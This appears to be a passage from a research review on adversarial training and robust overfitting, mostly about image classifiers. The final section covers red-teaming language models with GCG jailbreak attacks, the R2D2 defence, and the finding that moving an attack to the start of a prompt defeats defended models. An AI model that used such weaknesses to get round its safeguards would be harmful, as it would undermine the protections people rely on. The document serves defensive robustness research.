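*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) compares a static source of attacks with one that changes during training. The changing source is a generator that takes an image and produces a perturbation within the budget. It trains to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier trains to lower it. The classifier tended to overpower the generator, so the generator took five gradient steps on each batch before the classifier took one.

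For the static version, they attacked the training images through one conventionally trained network, using FGSM, PGD and a single step towards the least likely class. They trained a new classifier on these images and the clean ones, without the attacks computed on the classifier during training that Tramèr and colleagues had included. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/256. The separate source models had the same architecture as the classifiers but different random seeds.

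| Source of training attacks | No attack | Through the classifier itself | From a standard model | From a PGD-trained model | From a generator-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 87.17% | 11.35% | 85.19% | 67.41% | 70.98% |
| Moving generator | 91.08% | 44.28% | 79.48% | 74.04% | 66.74% |
| Live PGD | 75.30% | 41.16% | 74.23% | 55.72% | 73.09% |

The moving generator did far better than the static network under attacks on the classifier itself. Under transfer attacks, each did better in some comparisons, and Wang and Yu reached no definitive conclusion about which was better.

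Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of test sources. The static classifier had trained on attacks from a standard model, so attacks from another standard model resembled those it had trained on. The generator-trained classifier faced attacks from a model very similar to itself, which were usually the most damaging kind in these experiments. Only attacks from the PGD-trained model favour neither classifier. Against those attacks, the classifier trained with the moving generator did better on CIFAR-10, MNIST (95.24% against 88.12%) and house numbers (57.52% against 54.81%). I take this as weak evidence for the moving source, because it rests on one kind of test model and the generator-trained classifiers were also more accurate on clean images.

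The comparison changes the kind of perturbation as well as whether the source of the attacks changes during training, since a generator produces different perturbations from PGD. A better control would be to save the generator at regular intervals and train a second classifier on attacks from one saved version throughout. A third classifier could train on attacks from all the saved versions in their original order. All three classifiers would then train on the same kind of perturbation.

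Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, compared training on PGD attacks computed on the current model with training on attacks from a static copy. They used a network that had learned its features without labels, froze those features and trained only the final classifier. Training on the current model's attacks worked for small budgets but collapsed for larger ones. Trained on the static copy's attacks at a budget of 0.03, the classifier reached 98.7% accuracy on PGD attacks and 93.3% on clean images.

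The static source clearly did better in this comparison, but the results don't show which kind of training gives more robustness to live attacks, because the test attacks came from the undefended network and none were computed on the static-trained classifier itself. That classifier was also more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggests that it used the perturbations as a clue to the label, as in Section 5. It did gain some wider resistance, with 66.0% accuracy under attacks from a larger network, compared with 7.7% for the undefended classifier.

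### Reusing attacks from one update to the next

A moving source can also be the model's own recent past. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use this to make adversarial training cheaper. Ordinary training with $K$ steps of PGD needs about $K+1$ times as much computation as standard training. Their method, free adversarial training, gets the gradient for the attack from the same backward pass as the gradient for the parameters:

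1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to a batch of images.
2. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters and the images.
3. Update the parameters with the first gradient.
4. Move $\delta$ by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the second, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat on the same batch until it has had $m$ updates, then carry $\delta$ over to the next batch.

The attack is always slightly out of date, because its latest step used the parameters from before the last update. It can also take two steps to adjust when the gradient changes sign. If a coordinate of $\delta$ is at $+\varepsilon$, the first step brings it to zero and the second brings it to $-\varepsilon$. The first update on each new batch, which is one update in eight when $m=8$, uses a perturbation computed for different images.

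The delay did little harm on CIFAR-10. With eight replays of each batch, accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.82%, compared with 45.84% for seven-step PGD training, and training took 785 minutes instead of 5,418. Two replays gave 33.92%, and ten gave 46.31%. Teymourian and colleagues still use the eight-replay version as a baseline, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses free adversarial training to train its robust models.

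These results show that attacks one update old can train a robust model, but they do not measure how quickly attacks weaken, because the delay is one update for every value of $m$. Changing $m$ changes how many steps the attack takes on each batch and how many times in a row the model sees the same images.

### Reusing attacks from one epoch to the next

In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues measured more directly how long attacks stay effective as a model trains. They saved an adversarially trained model and its checkpoints from the three preceding epochs, and trained three more models in the same way from different random seeds. They then computed attacks on images using each of the three checkpoints and the three additional models, and tested the attacked images on the saved model.

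Attacks from all three earlier checkpoints kept more than 93% of their effect, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, whether measured by errors or by loss. Attacks from the separately seeded models transferred less well. (The text defines the ratio as the source's errors divided by the target's, but the results make sense only the other way round.)

So an attack can remain effective for at least three epochs, though the experiment covers only one part of training. The ratio compares the old attack's effect on the new model with its effect on its source, but whether the attack needs refreshing depends on how it compares with a live attack on the new model. If the old attack causes 47% error and a live one causes 48%, refreshing gains almost nothing. If the live one causes 60%, the old attack has become weak for training, even if it still causes as much error as it did on its source.

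Attacks can also become stronger as they accumulate across checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues took one PGD step on each successive checkpoint, starting each time from the previous result. After 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, the accumulated attack caused as much loss as 12 PGD steps on the latest checkpoint. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched 35 steps on the latest checkpoint.

The training method ATTA stores a perturbation for each image and improves it in every epoch. Early in training, the parameters change so much that old perturbations soon become useless, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA restarts them every ten epochs. Random crops and flips also misalign stored perturbations with the images, so ATTA reverses each crop or flip before storing the perturbation. Without this reversal, accuracy under PGD-20 was 42.55% instead of 50.96%, which shows that an attack can become outdated even when the model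 has barely changed.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, new attack each time | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| Free adversarial training, eight replays | 47.68% | 640 |
| ATTA, one step per epoch | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA, ten steps per epoch | 54.33% | 690 |

ATTA clearly saves time, but its gain in robustness may instead be due to robust overfitting in the PGD-10 model. PGD-10 training took 2.9 times as long as ten-step ATTA, although both take ten attack steps per image, so it probably ran for about three times as many epochs. That may have been long enough for robust overfitting. Testing both methods at their best checkpoints would show how much of the seven-point difference remains.

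Filling in the checkpoint table of Section 4 with losses instead of accuracies would give a fuller measurement. Researchers could divide each old attack's loss on a later checkpoint by the loss of a live attack on the same checkpoint. Plotting this ratio against the number of updates since the old attack was computed would show how long attacks stay effective early in training, late in training, and after each cut in the learning rate.

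### A paired run

An old checkpoint is still closely related to the model that trains on its attacks. To find out whether attacks must respond to the learner's own weaknesses, two models can train side by side on the attacks of only one. Call them A and B, and let $S_t$ be a batch of images that A's live attack has altered at iteration $t$. Both models take a gradient step on it:

$$\theta^A_{t+1}=\theta^A_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^A_t;S_t),\qquad \theta^B_{t+1}=\theta^B_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^B_t;S_t)$$

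Models A and B have the same architecture but different initial weights, and receive the same images in the same order. B's training data change throughout the run, as in ordinary adversarial training, but don't depend on what B learns. Researchers would run the three tests from Section 5 on both models at regular intervals, using A instead of the frozen network as the source.

| Result for B | Likely explanation |
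|---|---|
| As robust as A to live attacks | Changing attacks are enough, even if they respond to another model |
| Accurate on A's attacks and clean images, but not on live attacks | Robustness requires attacks on the learner's own weaknesses |
| Accurate on A's attacks, but not on clean images | B uses the perturbations to predict the labels |
| Test error on A's attacks rises when A's robust overfitting begins | The changing data, or the shared learning-rate schedule, can cause such a rise without feedback from the learner |

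In the two-feature example of Section 3, the gradient is the weight minus the mean of the attacked data. Both models receive the same data, so the difference between their weights is multiplied by $1-\eta$ at every update. With $\eta=0.1$, only 0.5% of the difference remains after 50 updates, and B becomes as robust as A even though none of the attacks were computed on B. Fixed attacks computed on the standard model had instead driven the weak weight to $-0.2$. In this example, it is enough for the attacks to keep changing. Deep networks can settle on different solutions from different starting points, so B may not follow A in the same way.

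Shared initial weights would ruin the experiment. If A and B start as copies and all other randomness is the same, they receive the same updates and remain identical, so A's attacks are also live attacks on B. If their initial weights differ only slightly, this may stay nearly true for much of the run. Independent initial weights avoid the problem but add chance differences, so the experiment needs several pairs. Measuring the transfer rate from A to B throughout training would show how separate the two models are.

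Even with independent weights, A's attacks will probably do less damage to B than to A, and weaker training attacks alone could leave B less robust. One could control for this by training a third model on its own live attacks, with a smaller budget so that its training loss matches B's. If B were still less robust than this model, weak attacks would be an unlikely explanation.

### The tandem experiment in reinforcement learning

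Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a paired experiment on agents that learn to play Atari games. They modelled it on a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals had the same visual experience but only one controlled their movement, and only that animal developed adequate vision.

In the tandem version, an active agent plays the game and a passive agent learns from the recorded play. The two agents have the same architecture and train on the same batches in the same order, but they start from different weights. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one, and extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse.

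These agents estimate the value of each possible action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. The passive agent may overestimate an action that the active agent rarely takes, and its training data then contain little to correct the mistake. If it played for itself, it would try the action, and its data would include the poor result. Model B could have a similar problem, because its data might lack the perturbations that fool B but not A. The analogy is imperfect because B gets a correctly labelled image in every example, and its mistakes do not change which image comes next.

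A second version of the experiment removed the difference in initial weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, copied it, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's continuing play. The copy started as a good player, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The equivalent for adversarial training is to copy a robust checkpoint, freeze the original and continue training the copy on attacks computed through the original. If the copy's robustness fell, different initial weights could not be the reason.

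They also varied how much of the passive agent's data came from its own play. A share of 10–20% greatly reduced the gap, and an equal mixture removed it. The same test could be run on model B by replacing 10%, 20% or 50% of A's attacks with attacks computed live on B. If a small share were enough to make B as robust as A, most of the attacks in a training run could come from another model.

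## Holding one part of a live run fixed

Researchers can also hold one part of a live run fixed, such as the learning rate or the strength of the attack. The attacks still depend on the model being trained, so the results apply more directly to real adversarial training than results obtained with another model's attacks. But any change to the model alters later attacks, which alter the model again, so the effects of the change are harder to trace.

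### Branching from a checkpoint

The cleanest version copies a run partway through:

1. Train as usual and save a checkpoint, with everything else the next update depends on: the optimiser's running averages, the batch normalisation statistics, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator.
2. Continue one copy without changes.
3. Change one component in a second copy, and keep the order of the images and all other settings the same.
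4. Test both copies at regular intervals, with the same strong attack computed separately on each.

The copies have the same history, so a later difference between them comes from the change or from chance. Continuing several unchanged copies with different random seeds shows how large a difference chance can produce. If two runs instead differ from the start, they may reach epoch 100 with different models, and a later gap between them could come from training before or after that epoch.

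| Component | What to change in one copy | How the change spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The rule for each attack step, or whether the attack is live at all | The model learns from different perturbations, so its parameters change |
| Attack strength | The budget or the number of steps | Losses rise, so the model fits different examples |
| Selection of examples | Which attacked images count towards the update | The model develops different weaknesses, which later attacks exploit |
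| Features | Whether the network can still change its learned features | The attack must work through the old features |
| Learning rate | Whether, when and how far it falls | The parameters move at a different speed, and so do the attacks |

The learnable attacks of Section 4 belong in the first row, although they differed from FGSM throughout training.

The two-feature example of Section 3 shows how quickly a change can spread. Suppose the weak weight is 0.037 and we cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 in one copy. In the unchanged copy, the weight turns negative after two updates and the attack on the weak feature reverses. With the lower learning rate, this takes 17 updates. We changed only the learning rate, but from the third update onwards the copies train on different data.

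A branch therefore measures the total effect of a change, including its effect on the attacks. A third copy could separate the direct effect from the effect through the attacks by using the lower learning rate but training on the attacks computed on the unchanged copy. Comparing it with the unchanged copy would show the effect of smaller steps with the same attacks, and comparing it with the second copy would show the added effect of the change in the attacks. In a deep network, the attacks computed on the unchanged copy would suit the third copy less and less well, so the comparison would be most reliable soon after the branch.

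### The learning rate

Of the components in the table, the learning rate has the strongest support as a cause of robust overfitting, given the results of *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* in Section 6. The paper also varied the size of the learning-rate cut, using a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for a running average of the model's weights, which is usually more robust than the latest weights.

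| Learning rate divided by | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Final accuracy under AutoAttack | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50.80% | 50.75% | 81.27% |
| 1.5 | 50.81% | 50.58% | 82.39% |
| 4 | 50.38% | 46.95% | 85.38% |
| 10 | 49.89% | 43.83% | 84.94% |

Larger cuts to the learning rate led to more overfitting, and the best checkpoint was no more robust. Lowering the rate gradually did not help either. Two smooth schedules that ended at the same low rate gave final accuracies of 44.08% and 44.63%, so the low rate itself seems to matter more than the sudden drop.

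The researchers see the memorisation described in Section 6 as an imbalance in which a low learning rate makes the learner too strong for the attack. When the learning rate was not cut, checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards still misclassified more than three-quarters of the attacked images that the model had misclassified at epoch 60.

They tested the harm from memorised features by branching from the checkpoint at epoch 100 and continuing adversarial training for ten epochs on altered versions of the training set. They changed each image by up to 4/255 to lower the adversarial loss, which adds non-robust features. For comparison, they trained on images with random noise of the same size. When they also cut the learning rate, stronger added features reduced robustness on test images more. Without the cut, the damage was much smaller.

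The timing and size of the cuts are good evidence that a low learning rate triggers robust overfitting in these runs. The evidence that it does so through memorised features is weaker. The branch shows that such features do harm when someone adds them to the images, but in the original run they would have to come from the live attacks, which also change after the cut. The third copy described above would help test this.

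### The strength of the attack

If the learner has become too strong for the attack, strengthening the attack should restore the balance. The researchers kept the cut in the learning rate but raised the training budget after it, along with the number of PGD steps. They still tested every model at 8/255, again using averaged weights:

| Budget after the cut | PGD steps | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Final accuracy under AutoAttack | Final clean accuracy |
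|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 10 | 49.89% | 43.83% | 84.94% |
| 10/255 | 12 | 50.89% | 46.13% | 82.48% |
| 12/255 | 15 | 50.99% | 47.66% | 80.25% |
| 14/255 | 17 | 50.28% | 48.53% | 76.70% |
| 16/255 | 20 | 49.58% | 48.53% | 73.11% |

At 16/255, the drop from best to final accuracy was only about one point, compared with six at 8/255, but the model lost almost 12 points of clean accuracy.

Weakening the learner also worked. The main method, ReBAT, combines a small cut in the learning rate with a penalty when the model's predictions differ from those of its averaged copy. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.22%, slightly above the 51.13% at its best checkpoint. At epoch 200, its robust accuracy on training images was about 65%, compared with over 80% for ordinary adversarial training.

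Both remedies make the training images harder to fit, and perhaps anything that did so would reduce robust overfitting, whether or not it restored a balance with the attack. I would therefore count the stronger attack as a change that helps, but not as separate evidence for the imbalance account. A useful control would make the images equally hard to fit in a way that does not depend on the model, such as adding random noise or wrong labels.

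### The selection of examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, asked which training examples cause robust overfitting. With small attack budgets, they saw no robust overfitting, and most attacked examples had a low loss. With large budgets, the losses were much more spread out, with many high and many low. Either the high-loss or the low-loss examples might be the cause, so they removed each group in turn from training at a budget of 8/255.

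Removing high-loss examples from about epoch 100 onwards left robust overfitting almost unchanged, but removing low-loss examples throughout training eliminated it. Most of the overfitting came from low-loss examples whose loss became low only after the learning rate was cut, rather than from those whose loss was already low. The main result also held on CIFAR-100 and a house-number dataset, with a larger network and under an $\ell_2$ budget.

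Yu and colleagues conclude that attacks on examples with low losses have become too weak for the current model, and that training on these examples does harm. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes the harm to examples with high losses. The two accounts may describe the same examples at different times. An image that was hard before the learning-rate cut and easy after it would count as low-loss in the first account and high-loss in the second. These would also be the images that, according to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, the model memorises.

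The removal experiment is less informative than it looks, because the model's own losses determine which examples are removed. Once the model fits an example well enough, that example is dropped, and training no longer pushes the model to fit it better. Removing low-loss examples therefore prevents the model from fitting the training set closely, regardless of why close fitting is harmful. The two removals also began at different times. A fairer comparison would start both from the same checkpoint at epoch 100, along with a third run that removes the same number of examples at random.

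Removing examples also wastes data, so Yu and colleagues developed MLCAT, which keeps them but raises their loss whenever it falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 they set the threshold at 1.5, which is the cross-entropy loss when the model gives the correct class a probability of $e^{-1.5}\approx22\%$. The method therefore affects every example for which the model gives the correct class a higher probability than 22%.

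They tried two ways of raising the loss. Loss scaling multiplies it until it reaches the threshold. This also multiplies the gradient, so an example with a loss of 0.1 gets 15 times its usual weight in the update. Weight perturbation instead moves the model's weights temporarily in the direction that raises the loss on low-loss examples, and computes the update from there. A pre-activation ResNet-18 gave these accuracies:

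| Training | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Under AutoAttack, the model trained with loss scaling was much less robust than one from ordinary adversarial training, although PGD-20 alone suggests that loss scaling almost eliminates overfitting. The model's accuracy barely fell during training, but it had little robustness to lose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say they designed loss scaling only to test the cause of overfitting, but that test also needs a model that first becomes robust.

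Weight perturbation passes that test, and most of its benefit probably comes from perturbing the weights rather than from selecting low-loss examples. An earlier method, adversarial weight perturbation, does much the same for all examples at once, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 49.94% to 49.69% in the comparison. Selecting low-loss examples added less than a point.

### The learned features

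A network learns both features and how to weight them. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, separated the two by freezing the features partway through training.

Their method approximates the network near its parameters $\theta_t$ at some epoch $t$:

$$f(x)\approx f_{\theta_t}(x)+(\theta-\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x)$$

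The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x)$ is a list of numbers that depends on the image but no longer on $\theta$, so it can serve as a fixed set of features. The dot product of two images' gradients, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the images are under these features. Training $\theta$ in this approximation is like training a linear classifier on the frozen features. An attack can still change the features' values by changing the image.

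The first term, $f_{\theta_t}(x)$, is the old network's output. Loo and colleagues dropped it in their main experiments, so the new classifier starts with an output of zero and keeps only the old network's features.

They first trained a ResNet-18 for up to 100 epochs, with or without attacks. They then froze its features and batch normalisation statistics and trained the new classifier for another 100 epochs. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with an attack budget of 4/255, half the usual size. The features come from epoch 100, except where the network was untrained.

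| Source of the features | Training on the frozen features | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Clean images | 34.11% | 0.00% |
| Untrained network | Live attacks | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| Standard training | Clean images | 85.06% | 41.41% |
| Standard training | Live attacks | 84.85% | 76.15% |
| Adversarial training | Clean images | 79.65% | 55.46% |
| Adversarial training | Live attacks | 81.23% | 57.50% |
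| Nothing frozen | Ordinary adversarial training | 81.58% | 51.77% |

The new classifier trained only on clean images, but with features from adversarial training it reached 55.46% accuracy under attack, so its robustness must have come from the features. Using live attacks in the second stage added only about two points.

Another experiment comes close to a true branch. They took the same adversarially trained network at epoch 10, which had 48.73% accuracy under PGD, and trained it on clean images with the features either frozen or free to change. Accuracy under PGD rose to 62.09% with frozen features, but fell to about 45% at both learning rates they tried when the features were free. The features had changed only slightly by their measure, so even small changes seem to matter. In the frozen version, letting the batch normalisation statistics change reduced accuracy to 19.45%.

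Between epochs 10 and 100 of the original run, the network's own accuracy under PGD rose from 48.73% to 51.77%, but the accuracy of a clean-trained classifier on its frozen features fell from 62.09% to 55.46%. The features may have become less robust even as the whole network became slightly more robust. Repeating this comparison with checkpoints from before and after robust overfitting would show whether overfitting damages the features or how the network weighs them.

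Training with live attacks on features learned without attacks reached 76.15%, over 24 points better than ordinary adversarial training. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for the gain. They suggest that learning the overall structure of the data first and robustness second may help, or that training is more stable when only the linear weights change.

I doubt that this figure measures real robustness. Loo and colleagues tested only with PGD, and warn that this attack was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against frozen-feature models. It reduced accuracy by less than nine points, compared with about 30 in ordinary adversarial training. Attacks computed on the frozen-feature models also transferred poorly to fully trained networks. Loo and colleagues take this to mean that the models use different features, but an attack that works poorly on frozen-feature models would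 give the same result. With loss scaling, accuracy under PGD-20 was 30 points higher than under AutoAttack, and PGD could be overstating robustness here too. AutoAttack and transfer attacks from ordinary networks would be the obvious tests.

Even if the accuracies are right, robust features do not fully explain the robustness of an ordinary run, because a network can evidently be far less robust than its features allow. The standard network had almost no robustness, but a classifier trained on its frozen features reached 41.41%, though results varied widely between repetitions.

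Loo and colleagues found that the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, with or without attacks, though the adversarial kernel took longer to settle at a budget of 8/255. The features may still change in important ways after that. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) points out that the kernel can keep changing as adversarial training continues, and robust overfitting usually begins after epoch 100, when Loo and colleagues' first stage had ended.

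### The form of the attack

PGD uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so a tiny change in the model can reverse a full-sized step. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, argue that this sensitivity is an important cause of robust overfitting. They measure it by the attack's expansiveness:

$$q_c=\sup_{(x,y)}\;\sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|_2>c}\frac{\|Q_\theta(x,y)-Q_{\theta'}(x,y)\|_2}{\|\theta-\theta'\|_2}$$

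This is the furthest an attacked image can move per unit of change in the parameters. It differs from the local dispersion of Section 6, which measures the response to small changes in the image. Ignoring parameter changes smaller than $c$ keeps the measure finite even when the attack jumps.

In the two-feature example, if the weak weight goes from 0.01 to $-0.01$, the attack on that feature moves by 0.6, which is 30 times the change in the weight. If the weight goes from 0.001 to $-0.001$, the attack still moves by 0.6, so the ratio is 300. Replacing $\mathrm{sign}(w)$ with the smooth function $\tanh(10w)$ limits the ratio to 3. The weak weight then settles at about 0.025 instead of jumping around zero, and robust accuracy is 91.7%, close to the best possible 91.9%.

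The theory behind the measure is algorithmic stability. Suppose two runs use the same random choices and training sets of $n$ examples that differ in only one. If their final models are nearly the same, neither can depend much on any single example, so the generalisation gap must be small. In adversarial training, the first difference in parameters also changes the attacks on all the shared examples, which can push the runs further apart. With the constants $K_\theta$ and $K_x$ from Section 2, and a loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the parameters, Tian and Mao bound the average distance between the models after $T$ updates:

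$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta'_T\|_2\;\le\;\frac{2L}{nK_\theta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{q_cK_x}{K_\theta}\Big)^t$$

A more expansive attack makes the bound larger. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows if the number of updates stays fixed, but it grows extremely fast during training. Even with no attack ($q_c=0$), the sum passes 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, after 15 updates, and real runs make tens of thousands of updates. The formula may identify a quantity that matters, but it is no use for estimating the size of the gap in a real run. Tian and Mao accept that an upper bound may not explain poor generalisation and rely on experiments to support the link.

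In those experiments, they replaced the sign of each gradient coordinate $g$ with $\tanh(\gamma g)$, which gets closer to the sign as $\gamma$ increases. They trained models for 200 epochs with ten attack steps and a budget of 8/255. Smaller values of $\gamma$ gave smaller gaps between training and test error, both on clean images and under attack. Test error under the training attack rose after the learning rate fell at epoch 100 when $\gamma=10^5$, but not when $\gamma=10$. Using the raw gradient also kept the gap small.

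But the models trained on smoother attacks were still vulnerable to ordinary PGD, even on their training images. They avoided a large gap partly because they never became robust to that stronger attack. As with loss scaling, avoiding robust overfitting does not necessarily make a run better.

Smoothing also shortens the attack's steps. If a gradient coordinate is 0.001 and $\gamma=10$, then $\tanh(0.01)\approx0.01$, so the step is about 1% of its usual length. Ten such steps move the input coordinate by about 0.2/255, far below the nominal budget of 8/255. Yu and colleagues found no robust overfitting with small budgets, so a weaker attack could explain the result without expansiveness. A fair control would be ordinary PGD with its budget reduced until it raises the loss as much as the smooth attack does.

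Tian and Mao also tested a family of attacks, indexed by $p$, that rescale the gradient so that its length does not affect the step size. Setting $p=\infty$ gives the usual sign of the gradient, $p=2$ gives the gradient divided by its length, and $p=1$ changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. Nearly every attack with $p\ge1.3$ produced a gap of more than 30 points between training and test error. The gap tended to grow with $p$, as the theory would suggest.

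With $p=1$, test error did not rise late in training, but that attack can change at most ten of an image's 3,072 coordinates in ten steps. The result for $p=2$ is more informative because that attack still led to overfitting, even though it doesn't use the sign function and its steps are about half as long as PGD's. The sign function is therefore not necessary for overfitting, although Tian and Mao can reply that the rescaled gradient is also highly sensitive when the gradient is small.

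All these models trained with their own attack from the first epoch, so the experiments do not show whether the sign function matters before or after overfitting begins. To separate the two periods, researchers could train with ordinary PGD until epoch 100, then switch one copy of the model to a smooth attack adjusted to raise the loss as much as PGD does at that point. If that copy kept its robustness under AutoAttack while the copy still training with PGD lost it, the sensitivity of the late attacks would be a likely cause of robust overfitting in the original run.

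## Refreshing attacks at intervals in language models and game players

An image attack takes a few gradient steps, so a training run can generate new attacks at every update. Attacks on language models and game-playing programs take far longer to produce. Text is made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't shift a prompt slightly along a gradient and has to search through possible replacements. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a strong attack of this kind, needs 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. Human writers may need a day to produce a few hundred attacks. Training one adversary to beat a Go program took 1,401 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

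These systems therefore train mostly on attacks made for older versions of the model. The refresh interval is the amount of training between one recomputation of the attacks on the current version and the next. Developers can use a fixed collection of attacks, refresh part of a pool each round, or train an attacker alongside the defender (the model under attack). Most of these attacks are limited by rules such as a maximum number of added tokens or the legal moves of a game, rather than by a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

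### Twenty rounds of human-written attacks

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) came close to a controlled test of the refresh interval. The task was natural language inference, here deciding whether a passage implies a given sentence. Three groups of paid workers wrote sentences about ten passages. The first group worked without a model, the second tried to fool a static model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The last two groups earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model, provided that other workers agreed on the correct answer.

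Each group wrote 550 sentences in each of 20 rounds. The researchers then trained the same starting model on each dataset and tested it on almost 1,000 examples that experts had written without a model. They also trained a second, newer model that had not been used to collect the data.

| Model the workers tried to fool | Sentences that passed checks | Distinct word pairs | Accuracy of the second model |
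|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,684 | 23,300 | 83.1% |
| Static | 7,102 | 24,800 | 84.6% |
| Updated each round | 6,911 | 25,600 | 85.8% |

The word-pair counts come from samples of equal size. For the first four rounds, sentences written without a model gave the starting model its highest accuracy. By round 20, the data from the updated model gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the data written without a model gave. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

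The most useful comparison is between the static and updated models. Both groups wrote new sentences in every round, but the static group wrote them against an outdated source model. The number of sentences was about the same, so the main planned difference was the age of the source model. However, the sentences written against the updated model were also more varied.

The second model gives some idea of how much diversity matters, because it did best on the data from the updated model even though those sentences were not tailored to its weaknesses. The advantage over the static data was smaller for this model than for the starting model, which suggests that tailoring may help too, although the two models also differ in other ways.

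Workers fooled the updated model less and less often over the 20 rounds, while their success rate against the static model stayed roughly constant. The updated model had therefore probably become harder to fool. If the workers had been running out of ideas, their success rate against the static model should have fallen too.

Wallace and colleagues ran each condition only once, with different workers. Their significance tests compare models on the same test examples, so they do not measure how much the results would vary with other workers. The experts did not write their examples to fool the final models, so the results measure accuracy on difficult sentences, not robustness to new attacks. On two standard tests with other passages, accuracy stayed about the same after training on any of the three datasets.

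The earlier *Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected three rounds of such data. Its test sets became harder as the models improved, so a model's scores on different rounds are not directly comparable. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by using one test set throughout.

### Pools of automated text attacks

Mazeika and colleagues developed R2D2, an early method for training language models against GCG. It borrows from the fast image methods of Section 7 and keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each of 500 updates, it draws eight attacks, improves them with five GCG steps on the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it restarts a fifth of the pool from scratch to keep the attacks varied.

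Each place in the pool comes up about 22 times during the run, so the attacks can improve gradually. Training took 16 hours on eight processors. Making all 4,000 attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken the same processors about a week.

GCG succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two versions of Llama 2, the most resistant of the other models. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as ones where another language model rewrites the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several kinds of attack. Gradient masking could also contribute to the difference between attacks, because GCG uses gradients to guide its search. Training a model on 180 fully developed but frozen attacks would help show how much renewing them mattered.

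Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models of different sizes as classifiers, for instance to recognise spam. In each round, they added 200 new attacks on the current model to a growing pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the success rate of new attacks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

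Those results are on live attacks, so they are good evidence of robustness to GCG. They do not show that refreshing the attacks caused the robustness, because the number of attacks and the amount of training also grew with every round. A control could add 200 attacks each round, all computed on the original model.

The robustness also depended on where the attack appeared in the text. Training used attacks at the end. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack slightly earlier in a spam test, large models kept most of their robustness, but when they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. Refreshing the attacks on each new model does not help against a kind of attack that the pool never contains.

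They also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. For every model size they studied, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. But the computation needed to attack a model, relative to that needed to defend it, grew with model size, so defence could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

### Fixed positions and renewed opponents in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo in 97% of games by exploiting its poor judgement of large circular groups of stones, although the adversary loses to amateurs.

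KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from hand-written positions that contained such groups. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended program, the adversary's win rate rose to 92%. The further training took only 8% of the computation used for the defence.

They then renewed the adversary over nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the improved defender.

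Testing every adversary against every defender produced a version of the checkpoint table in Section 4. With moderate search before each move, defenders and adversaries each usually beat all their earlier opponents. Old weaknesses did not return, unlike in the cycle of Section 3. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the defender's training data, which still included games from all previous rounds.

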